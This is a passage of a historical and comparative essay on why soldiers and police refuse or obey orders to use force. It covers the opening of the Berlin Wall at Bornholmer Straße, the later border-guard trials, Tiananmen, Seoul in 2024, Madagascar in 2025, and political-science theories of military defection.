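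At some point Ziegenhorn connected Jäger to a conference call with more senior Stasi officers and told him to keep quiet. One of them, who did not know he was listening, asked whether this Jäger could assess the situation realistically or was "simply a coward". Then the line went dead. Jäger had been on duty since eight that morning. He was also expecting test results the next day that he thought would show he had cancer, though they showed that he did not.

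At about 9:20 p.m. Jäger's superiors made one concession, telling him to let the loudest people out to West Berlin and invalidate their identity cards by stamping the photographs. The travellers did not know that the stamp deprived them of their citizenship and that the guards would not let them back in. Jäger thought this was illegal even under East German law, but he did it. The crowd soon realised that shouting got people through, and shouted more.

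Some of the first to leave were young parents who had wanted a quick look at the West while their children slept in East Berlin. They came back in high spirits, and the guards told them they could not go home. Ziegenhorn had told Jäger to readmit nobody, but Jäger let them in, and then several others who asked. He thought about telling Ziegenhorn but decided not to bother.

By 11:15 p.m. the crowd filled the surrounding streets. Jäger had about a dozen passport officers under him. Orte der Einheit counts around 35 uniformed men at the crossing, but Sarotte counts about 60 guards. The men had pistols, and heavier weapons in the guard post. Jäger asked his men whether they should shoot all these people or open up. Time's *Nov. 9, 1989* has him shouting a similar question at them as early as 11 p.m. and treats it as rhetorical. Shortly before 11:30 he rang Ziegenhorn again and said he was going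 to end all controls and let the people out. Ziegenhorn disagreed, and Jäger ended the call.

His men did not move at first, so he repeated the order. Two of them, Helmut Stöss and Lutz Wasnick, began to open the main gate by hand, and the crowd pushed through before they had finished.

### Checking the times

Most sources, including Hertle, Sarotte and Jäger himself, say the Bornholmer Straße crossing opened at 11:30 p.m. The Berlin monuments office's page *Bornholmer Straße* gives about 10:30 p.m., which is almost certainly wrong. At 10:42 p.m. a West German news programme announced that the gates in the Wall stood wide open, then switched to a live picture of a closed crossing. The broadcast time comes from metal strips set into the ground at the site, as transcribed in *My Berlin* (2017), on the travel blog fotoeins. According to another strip, 20,000 people had crossed the bridge by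 12:15 a.m.

That would be more than seven people a second for 45 minutes. A dense crowd on a wide bridge could cross that fast, but nobody was counting. Jäger also estimated more than 20,000, and the other figures may be based on his.

In 2009 another officer, Heinz Schäfer, claimed to have been the first to open a crossing. He said he had opened Waltersdorf, on the southern edge of the city, after seeing the announcement on television. He first told the story in a talk to schoolgirls that year, according to a Telegraph report partly reprinted in History News Network's *East Germans may have arrived in West Berlin hours before previously thought* (2009). According to the blog Walled in Berlin, he claimed to have let people through from 8:30 or 9 p.m. No television crew was there, so nobody can check his claim. The blog suggests that his account would explain reports of East Berliners in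 the West hours before 11:30 p.m.

The 9:20 departures from Bornholmer Strasse explain most of those reports just as well. Schäfer also said that he first had to unload the "self-shooting guns", but Hertle's chronicle *Sofort unverzüglich* dates the dismantling of the self-firing devices on the border with West Germany to 1983 and 1984. A small crossing could have opened early without attracting attention, but Schäfer's account, given twenty years later, is not enough to establish that one did. Bornholmer Strasse remains the first crossing known to have abandoned its controls. Most of the others in the inner city followed by midnight, and those on the outskirts by about 1 a.m.

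### Disobedience or no orders?

Sarotte writes that Jäger "disobeyed direct orders". Hertle writes that the guards had no information on the new policy and no orders from the military leadership, and that those at Bornholmer Strasse decided "on their own". Newspapers that interviewed Jäger for the 25th anniversary mostly took Hertle's view, while the American radio report in KALW's *The Man Who Disobeyed His Boss And Opened The Berlin Wall* (2014) took Sarotte's.

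The accounts differ because they describe different orders. Jäger had a standing order to let nobody through without valid papers, and Ziegenhorn repeated it in call after call. But Jäger had no instructions on how to keep thousands of people out, or on whether to shoot.

| Time | Instruction from above | What Jäger did | Form of defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 7 p.m. | Nothing has changed; send people away | Told them to come back the next day | None |
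| About 9:20 p.m. | Let out the loudest, invalidate their cards, readmit nobody | Let them out and had the cards stamped | None |
| Later that evening | The same | Readmitted the parents and some others without reporting it | Stalling |
| Shortly before 11:30 p.m. | Ziegenhorn objected to opening the border | Told him he would do it anyway | Open refusal |

Jäger therefore did disobey, and more openly than anyone in Moscow whose conduct can be confirmed. But the order he refused was to go on checking papers. His superiors had never raised the use of weapons at the crossing, so his decision not to use them was inaction without orders. We cannot tell from his refusal to keep the gate shut whether he would have obeyed an order to fire.

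Schabowski's press conference also gave Jäger some cover, and he told his interviewer that he would never have given the order without it. Schabowski was a Politburo member who outranked every officer Jäger could reach by telephone, and he had said on television that people could go. When Jäger refused Ziegenhorn, he could tell himself that he was doing what the party leadership had announced. His own government had given him this justification by mistake, whereas Yevdokimov in Moscow needed a rival president to provide it.

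The evidence is weakest for the telephone call. In Sarotte's version, Jäger announced a decision. In Orte der Einheit, he reported that the crossing could not hold and "we have to open" it, which is closer to what Straßenburg told Dickel in Leipzig. Whether Jäger was refusing or reporting on the situation may depend on his tone of voice, and the published versions of the call rely on his account.

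### Who opened the Wall

"I didn't open the wall," Jäger told the radio reporter. "The people who stood here, they did it." He said the same in The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall*, adding that he could take credit only for the lack of bloodshed.

As a former Stasi officer in a reunited Germany, he may find modesty more comfortable than fame. But he also says that he and his men cried with humiliation when the barrier went up, because they felt that their superiors had betrayed them and that they had failed too. Someone inventing a heroic past would probably have left that out.

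Other witnesses support Jäger's account of the pressure from the crowd. People had already pushed aside a fence in front of the crossing. Jäger thought they would overrun his men and beat them with their own truncheons, and a colleague said that if the guards had fired, the crowd would have hanged them from the flagpole. Rainer Eppelmann, a pastor and opposition activist, remembers lifting a barrier with others once they realised the guards were not allowed to do it. He may be describing a different barrier from the one Stöss and Wasnick opened, since the crossing had several.

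Sarotte thinks the man on duty mattered more than Jäger allows. She writes that the outcome could have been very different under another officer, because some of Jäger's Stasi colleagues later recalled being anxious to start "spraying bullets". She also argues that an officer who was healthy and had not been insulted might have kept obeying.

The other crossings are evidence against the second part of her argument. Within about half an hour, officers at most of the inner-city checkpoints had also given way, and Jäger's wait for a cancer diagnosis is unlikely to explain their decisions. In the chapter headings of his chronicle, Hertle quotes "Open everything!" for Sonnenallee and "Pull back, let them go!" for Invalidenstrasse. These officers were under the same pressure, though by then they may also have heard that Bornholmer Strasse was open, which would have made it easier to follow. Jäger's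 anger and fear for his health probably explain the timing of the opening better than the opening itself.

Her first argument is harder to answer. No one knows how many crossings would have opened by midnight if one frightened officer had fired into a crowd of 20,000.

Hertle gives the crowd and the broadcasters most of the credit. His shorter essay, *The Fall of the Berlin Wall*, treats the night as a self-fulfilling prophecy in which television reported an open border, people went to see it, and their numbers forced the guards to open it. This explains why the crowds came and why they were so sure of their rights, but it leaves open why the guards gave way peacefully, which depended partly on what they thought they could do with their guns.

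### Firearms at the border before and after April 1989

Jäger maintains that border guards never had orders to shoot people who crossed illegally, and that they could use lethal fire only if their own lives were in danger. This is untrue for most of the Wall's history. Hertle counts at least 140 deaths at the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, including shootings by guards, accidents and suicides after failed escapes.

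The written law was more cautious than the practice. The Border Act of 1982 allowed guards to fire as a last resort, to prevent what appeared to be a serious crime, and required them to spare life if possible. But under the criminal code, an illegal crossing could count as a serious case just because people escaped together. According to judgments in the later trials, superiors told guards before their shifts to prevent every breakthrough and to arrest "border violators" or destroy them.

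Chris Gueffroy, a 20-year-old waiter, died trying to cross the Wall while the order to shoot was still in force. Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Wall, reconstructs the case from court and Stasi files. Gueffroy was due to begin military service in May 1989 and decided to leave with a friend, Christian G. They had heard that the order had been lifted. They also chose a date when they thought the Swedish prime minister would be visiting East Berlin, because they could not imagine guards firing during a state visit, but he had already left.

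Late on 5 February, Gueffroy and Christian G. climbed the inner wall and set off an alarm at the signal fence. Two guards opened fire as the men ran towards the last barrier, a metal fence three metres high. The men turned and ran along it, and two more guards fired at them. One of these guards, about 40 metres away, crouched and aimed single shots at Gueffroy's feet. He hit them, but Gueffroy, apparently in shock, did not react, so the guard aimed higher and hit him in the heart. Christian G. survived with injuries, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for a "severe case" of attempted illegal crossing.

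The Stasi told Gueffroy's mother that he had taken part in an attack on a military security zone. Western newspapers worked out the truth from a death notice that his brother had managed to place in an East Berlin paper, and foreign protests followed. On 3 April Honecker revoked the order to shoot fugitives. His government had always denied that any such order existed, so a guard who killed someone could not have produced it in his defence. Lebed complained of the same problem in the Soviet army.

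Jäger's description of the rules fits the seven months after April 1989. He may have been remembering that period, or speaking only of passport officers, whose work differed from that of the soldiers patrolling the strip. He said that guards at Bornholmer Strasse had fired one warning shot in his 25 years there.

On the night of 9 November, the rule about threatened lives gave Jäger limited guidance. He thought his men's lives were in danger, so an officer who wanted to shoot could have claimed self-defence. On 3 November Krenz had signed an order forbidding the use of firearms in connection with demonstrations in Berlin, mainly because of a huge rally planned for 4 November. In his interviews, Jäger mentions the older rule but not this order.

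The April revocation probably helped prevent shooting in November, since it made clear to every unit that the leadership no longer wanted deaths at the Wall, but its effect can't be separated from that of the crowd. Nearly everything else had also changed since February, when four soldiers faced two fugitives at night, with no cameras, no announcement from the Politburo and no risk to themselves. A guard who shot into the crowd of thousands at Bornholmer Strasse would have been overwhelmed within seconds.

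No one tested the guards afterwards by ordering them to close the border again. The leadership raised the alert level of elite army units on 10 November and called the whole Stasi in to work, but deployed neither. Gorbachev told the East German leaders that they had acted properly and, according to his foreign minister, strongly advised them not to shed blood.

### The trials of guards and leaders

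Karin Gueffroy, Chris's mother, pressed charges in January 1990, while East Germany still existed. Four former guards went on trial in Berlin the following year, the first of many such trials. In January 1992 the court sentenced Ingo H., who had fired the fatal shot, to three and a half years in prison for manslaughter. It gave the others suspended sentences or acquitted them.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, overturned the verdict. The text of Chronik der Mauer dates the decision to March 1994, but its footnote cites a judgment of 25 March 1993, which is probably correct. The judges thought the lower court had paid too little attention to the guard's place at the very bottom of the military hierarchy. In their view, the people responsible for the border had yet to answer for it, and the guards were "to a certain degree also victims of the border regime". At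 the retrial Ingo H. received a suspended sentence of two years, and most later cases followed this pattern. Chronik der Mauer describes this as exonerating the gunmen, which goes too far, because Ingo H. was still guilty of a killing and was only spared prison.

Prosecutors then moved up the chain of command. Courts sentenced Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, to seven and a half years in prison, and Fritz Streletz, his deputy and the secretary of the National Defence Council, to five and a half. They treated such men as perpetrators in their own right, although the soldiers who fired the shots were also guilty. In 1997 Krenz was sentenced to six and a half years, and the same court convicted Schabowski. Honecker was too ill to complete his trial, and the court released him in 1993.

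### When a soldier must refuse

The defendants argued that they had broken no East German law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not a crime at the time, and some defendants took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights on that basis. The court decided two of these cases on 22 March 2001 and found no violation in either.

In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany*, the judges unanimously refused to let East Germany's leaders rely on the practice they had established at the border as though it were the law. That practice contradicted the country's own constitution and statutes and the international human rights obligations it had accepted, all of which protected human life.

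*K.-H. W. v. Germany* concerned a border guard who was 20 when he shot a man swimming across the Spree in 1972. A German court had given him a suspended sentence of less than two years. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that his political schooling, his orders and the punishment he might have faced had put him in a difficult position, but it held that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly infringed both his own country's legal principles and internationally recognised human rights, above all the right to life. The vote was 14 to 3, and the dissenters doubted that a soldier so young and junior could have foreseen that he was committing a crime.

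A soldier need not examine every order for legality, and is usually excused if he misjudges a doubtful case. He must refuse only when the illegality is plain to anyone, and the courts thought that shooting an unarmed person for trying to leave the country met that test.

East Germany's criminal code already had a clause close to the one that the deputy Anatoly Shabad wanted for the Soviet armed forces and that Shaposhnikov's ministry rejected. Section 258 protected soldiers who carried out orders unless doing so manifestly violated international law or the criminal law, and it exempted from punishment those who refused such orders. East Germany's experience gives some support to Shaposhnikov's doubts, since despite the clause, the state instructed its guards to destroy fugitives and never prosecuted a guard for doing so.

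The dissenters' objection is therefore serious. A young conscript learns the law mainly from what happens to the people around him, and the army congratulated guards who stopped escapes. The majority's best reply is that he could see for himself that a man swimming away was no threat. I think that reply better supports the view that the killing was wrong than the claim that he could have foreseen a conviction.

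### What verdicts can show about choices made earlier

The trials produced better evidence about the shootings than about the decision to shoot. In the Gueffroy case, the court had evidence of the measured distances and the order of the shots, as well as two statements by Christian G. He gave one to the Stasi the day after the shooting and the other to the West Berlin police in December 1989, so neither side could have influenced both statements. Ingo H. aimed at the feet before he aimed higher, which shows that a guard under orders still had some choice.

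The guards' explanations are weaker evidence. By 1991 every defendant had reason to stress his orders, his fear of punishment and his bad aim, and the state that might have contradicted him no longer existed. How much the judges blamed each man also depended on how free he had been to refuse. After the Federal Court of Justice called the guards partial victims, defence lawyers had good reason to present them that way.

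The court cases also leave out most of the guards who held back. Prosecutors needed a victim, so they investigated the nights when somebody fired. Hertle estimates that about 40,000 East Germans got through the border fortifications between the building of the Wall and its fall, more than 5,000 of them in Berlin. Some may have escaped because a soldier looked the other way or missed on purpose, but such soldiers had good reason to keep quiet at the time, and no court later had cause to look for them.

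The verdicts came too late to have influenced anyone at Bornholmer Strasse. If Jäger's men feared punishment that night, the punishment they described was being hanged from the flagpole.

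## Comparative case studies of when security forces defect

The Soviet and East German evidence supports crowd size, doubt about who would win, and fear of taking the blame as explanations for the refusals. Political scientists try to separate these explanations by comparing countries. If troops fired on a large, peaceful crowd in one capital but held back from a similar crowd in another, the crowd's size and peacefulness alone can't explain the difference.

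The Arab uprisings of 2011 are unusually good material for comparison. Bou Nassif, in *Endgames*, stresses that the protests were very similar in size, grievances and peaceful conduct but ended very differently. Barany, in *Comparing the Arab Revolts*, sorts six countries by what the regular army did. Soldiers backed the revolt in Tunisia and Egypt, split in Libya and Yemen, and turned their guns on demonstrators in Syria and Bahrain.

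Most of the theories that follow concern popular revolts against dictators, so they fit Leipzig better than Moscow, where the crowd was defending an elected president against a coup.

### Whether officers can outlive their rulers

Eva Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, separates a force's capacity to repress from its will to do so. Capacity depends on money and foreign support. The Arab rulers of 2011 all had enough tanks and men, except perhaps Bahrain's, who needed Saudi help. Their forces differed in their will to repress, which Bellin traces to the character of the military and the number of protesters.

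Bellin calls an army institutionalised when it promotes on merit, keeps public office apart from private gain and has an identity separate from the regime. Its officers can imagine a career after the ruler falls. In a patrimonial army, officers owe their posts to family, sect or personal loyalty and often profit from corruption, so they expect a new government to ruin them. Bellin's examples of the violence such officers will use include Rifaat al-Assad, the Syrian president's brother, who massacred tens of thousands of people in Hama in 1982.

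The crowd matters because shooting can damage the army itself. Officers risk little by firing on a few violent men, but if they fire on thousands of peaceful people who resemble their own soldiers, they risk desertions and lose their standing as defenders of the nation. Bellin therefore expects defection when an institutionalised army faces a large, peaceful and representative crowd. Tunisia had a small professional army with no business ties to the president, and it faced more than 10,000 people in the centre of the capital. In Bahrain a Sunni army under a Sunni king faced mostly Shia protesters and fired. Egypt's army was professional, which favoured defection, but it also ran businesses under the regime's protection, which favoured loyalty. Bellin admits that the outcome there was open until the end.

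Moscow fits her account fairly well. Soviet generals' careers could outlast the Emergency Committee, as Grachev's did, and the people around the White House could have been their neighbours. Her remark that soldiers shoot more readily at people they see as "other" also fits Vilnius, where Alpha attacked through a crowd of Lithuanians.

East Germany's large, peaceful crowds fit Bellin's argument, but the Stasi's behavior does not. The Stasi existed to protect the SED and had no future without it, so Bellin's reasoning implies that its officers should have fought hardest. Yet Leipzig's Stasi chief thought force could no longer work, and a Stasi lieutenant colonel opened the Wall. Bellin also argues that once a protest overwhelms the police, it is enough to study the army. But the decisive actors in Leipzig were police commanders, and those in Moscow included a KGB unit.

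The sociologist Sharon Nepstad pays more attention to what protesters can do. Her *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (2016) lists ten influences on defection. Rulers can punish disloyal troops, pay loyal ones and favour one ethnic group. Protesters can raise the political and moral costs of loyalty, appeal to soldiers' honour, and make desertion less dangerous, for instance by offering sanctuary. The remaining three are the structure of the military, natural wealth and foreign alliances. Her earlier article, *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013), singles out two factors as particularly influential: whether troops benefit from the regime, and whether the international response makes the regime look fragile to them.

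Hosni Mubarak had enriched Egypt's army, but his son Gamal threatened its assets, so officers had a financial reason to let the family fall. Bahrain's king had foreign support. Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 troops, the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police, and the United States wanted to protect its base there, so Bahraini soldiers had little reason to think their government was about to collapse.

Judging by benefits alone, Alpha, an elite KGB unit, and the Stasi should have obeyed. The perceived fragility of their regimes explains their behavior better. Saudi troops reassured Bahrainis, while the inactive Soviet garrison in East Germany had roughly the opposite effect on local commanders. However, perceived fragility cannot explain why the Leipzig police used force on some days and not on others.

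Nepstad places troops' behavior on a scale from loyalty through shirking, selective compliance, desertion and outright disobedience to mutiny. Shirking and selective compliance correspond to stalling. The scale does not cover men who receive no clear order, so Jäger's restraint with firearms is hard to place on it.

### Favourites, outsiders and doubters

Terence Lee's account of personal rule nearly contradicts Bellin's. *Defect or defend* (Lee 2015) compares the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and of Suharto in Indonesia in 1998 with failed uprisings in China and Burma. Lee argues that a personalist ruler concentrates power and hands out promotions as favours. Officers who lose out have no institution in which to pursue their grievances, and mass protest gives them a chance to act. Where leaders share power through working institutions, rivals can bargain inside the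 regime, and Lee attributes the failed uprisings in China and Burma to this sturdier kind of authoritarianism. In a review, Sana Jaffrey called the argument a "marked departure" from dominant theories.

Both theories can be right if the effect of favouritism depends on whom it excludes. Bahrain's rulers made it hard for Shia citizens to become soldiers, so the army contained few people with cause for resentment. A ruler who promotes friends ahead of other officers, but leaves those officers in their posts, makes enemies of people who command troops.

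The Soviet Union and East Germany were party-states, much closer to China than to Marcos's Philippines, so Lee's classification would have predicted that their forces would defend them. That prediction fails for Moscow, but Lee's mechanism still holds. By August 1991 the institutions for settling disputes had broken down, since one group of leaders had locked up the president and another leader was issuing orders from the White House. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* describes the officer corps and the top of the Defence Ministry as deeply divided by these events. In East Germany the party's institutions still worked well enough to remove Honecker on 18 October, but the Leipzig police had given up nine days earlier, without any visible faction of aggrieved officers.

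Theodore McLauchlin, who compared rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran, distinguishes two ways rulers keep soldiers loyal. Some rely on individual incentives such as pay, promotion and punishment. These work only as long as soldiers expect the regime to survive, so a rebellion makes every soldier reassess its strength, and widespread doubt can itself cause the regime to collapse. Other rulers favour one ethnic group and treat the rest as suspect. Members of the favoured group then have no alternative to the regime, and a rebellion by other groups may lead soldiers from those groups to defect while the favoured group stays loyal.

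This theory is the best match for Moscow. The Soviet services relied on career incentives and surveillance, and officers spent three days judging whether the committee would last. Stepashin's explanation, that KGB staff stalled because they felt the coup would fail, nearly restates the theory. It also fits the night of 9 November, when one border crossing after another opened within about half an hour. It fits Leipzig less well, because Straßenburg thought on 9 October that he could not move the crowd, and there is no evidence that he thought the state was finished.

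Reul and Bhavnani (2023), in *How loyalty trials shape allegiance to political order*, studied East Germany using a computer model of individuals deciding whether to stay loyal, which they checked against qualitative evidence. They argue that under Honecker the state expected so much loyalty that it mistook ordinary behaviour for disloyalty, and that these mistakes set off cascades of real defection. The model deals with allegiance to the political order in general, so it explains little about how police acted on a particular evening, but it suggests why the party might have had fewer committed defenders by 1989 than its membership figures implied.

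### Long checklists and professional habits

Zoltan Barany distrusts explanations that rest on one or two causes. In *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013), he sets out the questions an intelligence analyst should ask to predict how a country's army will respond to a revolution. They fall into four groups, in descending order of importance: the armed forces themselves, above all their internal cohesion; the state's treatment of them and the clarity of its orders; the protests; and the outside world, including the chance of foreign intervention and the example of revolutions in neighboring countries.

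Two of the definite predictions on the list fit Moscow and Leipzig poorly. Barany expects conscripts to sympathise with a broad revolt and professionals to follow their commanders, but conscripts charged the crowd in Leipzig on 2 October, while Alpha's career officers balked in Moscow. He also expects elite units to be more loyal than the regular army, although he notes that in December 1960 Ethiopia's Imperial Guard tried to overthrow the emperor it protected.

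Two less famous items fit Moscow and East Germany much better. The first is that armies need unambiguous orders from their political masters and respond differently to hesitant or contradictory ones, like those from the Emergency Committee and the officers Jäger spoke to by telephone. The second is that commanders who have never had to make large decisions may freeze when they must. Barany's example is Iran, where the Shah personally oversaw every promotion above the rank of major in an army of 400,000, and his generals could not act without him in 1979. The Leipzig district command's dependence on Berlin looks similar.

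Barany's list of factors is long enough to fit any result. If the Leipzig police had attacked, a reader could have explained it by pointing to cohesive forces, a generous state and written instructions from Honecker. Barany acknowledges that no model will give the answer once the analyst fills in the variables, and he titles his four closing sketches, of Romania, Burma, Tunisia and Bahrain, "with 20/20 hindsight".

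Brian Taylor looks for a more durable explanation in officers' beliefs about their job. His *Politics and the Russian Army* examines every actual or potential military intervention from Peter the Great to Vladimir Putin and finds an organisational culture opposed to acting against the political leadership. His *Russia's Passive Army* tests this explanation against the rival idea that internal divisions kept the army out of politics between 1992 and 1999, when the state was very weak and the army's interests were under threat. He considers both plausible but thinks culture explains more. According to PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Military Outside Politics*, most Russian officers believe it is not their job to decide who rules.

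In August 1991, officers could not obey anyone without deciding who ruled. A norm of obedience to the legitimate leader cannot guide an officer who has two of them, and the likely result is the delay and neutrality that most officers showed. The norm also explains why the generals sent tanks into Moscow on the first morning, when the order came through the usual channel. It explains less about Alpha, which was not part of the army. Taylor also observes that troops can sometimes have as much influence by staying in the barracks as by leaving them, and the units that failed to join the assault are good examples.

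| Author | Forces tend to hold back when | Moscow, August 1991 | East Germany, autumn 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellin | Officers can survive the ruler's fall and the crowd is large and peaceful | Mostly right | Right about the crowd, wrong about the Stasi |
| Nepstad | Troops gain little from the regime or think it fragile | Right on fragility, wrong on benefits | Same, but cannot separate 7 from 9 October |
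| Lee | Personal rule has split the officer corps | Wrong on regime type, right that officers split | Wrong |
| McLauchlin | Loyalty rests on incentives and the regime looks weak | Right | Good for 9 November, doubtful for Leipzig |
| Barany | Cohesion, treatment, orders and crowd point that way on balance | Right on orders, wrong on elite units | Right on orders and crowd, wrong on conscripts |
| Taylor | Officers think ruling is not their business | Right for the army | Outside his cases |

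Most of these conditions change slowly. The Leipzig police had the same structure, privileges and professional habits on 7 and 9 October but acted differently. Bellin's point about numbers is more useful here than her point about institutions.

### Beijing, 1989: a general whom the army could replace

*Nonviolent revolutions* (Nepstad 2011) compares East Germany with China, where peaceful mass protests against a communist government ended very differently in 1989. Beijing is also the clearest case in which a senior commander openly refused orders but the operation went ahead.

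Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the Chinese military's most prestigious units. Little first-hand evidence about his refusal to carry out the martial law order was public until November 2025, when a six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online. According to NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* (2025), the trial took place on 17 March 1990, and Wu Renhua, a scholar who had taken part in the protests, shared the video. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English transcript that condenses much of the witness testimony.

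Xu was in hospital with kidney stones when headquarters summoned him on 18 May 1989. At about 4 p.m. the leaders of the Beijing Military Region told him to bring 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May. He asked what "other weapons" meant and was told heavy machine guns. He replied that this was a mass political movement and called mainly for a political solution. If force was necessary, he said, police should be enough, and field troops could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He doubted that soldiers could carry out such a task when "good people and bad people are mixed together", and said that an officer who carried it out might become a sinner in the eyes of history.

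Xu's superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on. He replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him, but he went to the duty room and relayed the order over a secure telephone to Wang Fuyi, his army's political commissar, adding that he himself could not command. Colleagues failed to change his mind that night. Xu told the judges that he thought the unit should resolutely carry out the order but that he, as an individual, was unwilling to take part.

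The core of this account is unusually well supported. Prosecution witnesses, Xu's handwritten notes of the meeting and his own admissions agree on it, even though he was on trial for this conduct and had good reason to deny it. He disputed only some of the wording. The indictment accused him of objecting that such an order should come from the state and not the party, which would have been a serious political offence. Xu said he had never thought this, though he may have been softening his words. Headlines such as Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* go further than the transcript. The order of 18 May was to enter the city armed and enforce martial law, and Xu refused because he foresaw where that might lead.

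The deployment went ahead without Xu. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* recounts that soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or by some estimates thousands, on 3 and 4 June. Xu lost his command, and a court sentenced him in secret.

Xu's defence lawyer argued that "passive non-execution" was a lesser offence than obstructing the troops, and Xu stressed that he had not stood in their way. This helped him in court, but it also explains why his refusal had so little effect. An army can replace an officer who refuses if someone else can give the same order to the same men in time. Xu's superiors had a working chain of command, a political commissar they could reach by telephone and about two weeks before the killings. Jäger's superiors would have had to find another officer and get him through a crowd of thousands in a few minutes.

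A refusal can also encourage others to refuse, but the evidence for this in Beijing is less clear. Prosecutors read out foreign news reports of Xu's refusal and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called him a "Hero of Democracy", and they complained that he had emboldened the protesters and made the troops' task harder. If other officers were wavering, rumours of his refusal might have persuaded them to refuse too. But the leadership had time to try a different general and a different approach, and enough units obeyed.

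Beijing mostly supports Lee's theory, which classes China as a power-sharing regime whose army holds together. The case fits Bellin's theory less well, because a large, mostly peaceful crowd that resembled the soldiers should have deterred them. She could answer that Chinese officers' careers depended on the party's survival, but so did those of Stasi officers. An essay in The New York Review of Books contrasts the Chinese communists, who had won power in their own war, with the East European governments, which Soviet arms had imposed. That difference may help explain why East German officials felt so exposed once Soviet support was gone, but it does not explain Moscow, where the regime was as home-grown as China's and its forces still balked.

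### Seoul, 2024: delay under a three-hour limit

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, whose members could demand an end to martial law by majority vote. They did so about two and a half hours later, with troops in the building, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office on 4 April 2025. It found that he had told the head of the army's special forces to break down the doors of the National Assembly and bring out the people inside. It credited citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police for the Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his commander had ordered him to go in and pull out lawmakers, and that he had told the troops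 following him not to cross a bridge over the Han River. In February 2026 a court in Seoul convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

In the terms used for Moscow, this was stalling. The order lost its legal basis once a majority of members had voted, so soldiers only had to move slowly until then. The court's judgment is better evidence than most officers' memoirs because judges tested the testimony against other witnesses, though several of those witnesses faced charges themselves and had reason to stress their reluctance.

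| Who balked | What the rulers needed | Time available | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Beijing, May 1989 | A commander for one army | About two weeks | His political commissar and other generals |
| Jäger, Berlin, November 1989 | A closed gate, that night | Minutes | None within reach |
| Alpha, Moscow, August 1991 | A unit to clear the White House | One night | None ready; the army also held back |
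| Alpha and Vympel, Moscow, October 1993 | Capture of the parliament | A few hours | Tanks and a paratroop regiment |
| Cho's troops, Seoul, December 2024 | An empty chamber before the vote | Under three hours | Special forces in the building, who also moved slowly |

Rank does not predict which refusals worked. Xu, a general commanding an army, failed, while a lieutenant colonel at a gate succeeded. The refusals that worked came late and close to the point of action, when superiors had no time to bypass them. In Moscow and Seoul, the units that could have served as substitutes were also stalling, so one unit's reluctance alone would probably not have been enough.

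### Madagascar, 2025: refusal becomes a seizure of power

Officers have power over a ruler who cannot replace them, and they may use it. Protests over electricity and water cuts broke out in Madagascar on 25 September 2025. On 11 October, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit left their barracks on the edge of the capital, called on the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot" and joined the demonstrators, DW reported.

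On 12 October the unit declared that it was taking control of Madagascar's entire armed forces, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025), and installed its own choice, General Démosthène Pikulas, as army chief. The minister endorsed Pikulas. President Andry Rajoelina fled. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and the unit's leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced "We have taken the power", as Taha (2025) reported in *Madagascar protests*. The charity Money for Madagascar (2025) wrote that day that officers of the army, gendarmerie and police would form a council to take over the president's role. Randrianirina took office as interim president on 17 October, six days after the refusal.

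CAPSAT was an unlikely unit to be ordered to fire on crowds. Some reports call it elite, but its full name describes a corps for personnel, administrative and technical services. As far as the reports show, its soldiers refused an order they might be given later. Their declaration served as a public signal to other units, whereas Xu had spoken to a few superiors in a conference room and then passed the order on.

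AFP's *Madagascar army installs new chief, president denounces power grab* (2025) reports that the unit also played a major role in the 2009 coup that first brought Rajoelina to power. AFP's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025) describes Randrianirina as a long-standing opponent of the president. It is therefore hard to say how far the soldiers acted to protect demonstrators and how far the demonstrations gave a hostile colonel his opportunity. Different men in the unit could have had different motives. Lee's account of disgruntled officers who use a protest fits the leader well, and Barany's attention to rivalries between units fits the rest.

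Nepstad had warned protesters about this danger, advising them to encourage disobedience rather than mutiny and to be wary of too much collusion with the armed forces. She gives the example of Egypt in 2013, quoting Erica Chenoweth, who saw signs that officers and organisers had coordinated for months to remove President Mohamed Morsi. On Madagascar, ADF Magazine quotes the researchers Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell as saying that many coups are "staged not to advance revolutionary demands but to contain them".

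Madagascar complicates the idea of soldiers as a check on rulers. The unit's refusal probably protected people in the street that weekend, but it also gave a few officers the presidency, and nobody was in a position to refuse them. Jäger and Alpha's officers went home afterwards, partly because a reforming party leadership in East Berlin and an elected president in Moscow were ready to govern.

### Syria: an army that kept firing

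Syria offers a fairer test of the theories than most countries because Bellin and Barany made their predictions while the war was still going on. Bellin, who finished her article in October 2011, thought the government could survive if it repressed the protests with units made up entirely of Alawites, the minority to which the Assad family belonged. If the revolt forced it to use the wider army, whose ordinary soldiers were mostly Sunni, she expected defections that would put it in "mortal peril". Barany, writing in 2013, expected the Alawite officers to fight to the end because they could expect no mercy if they lost.

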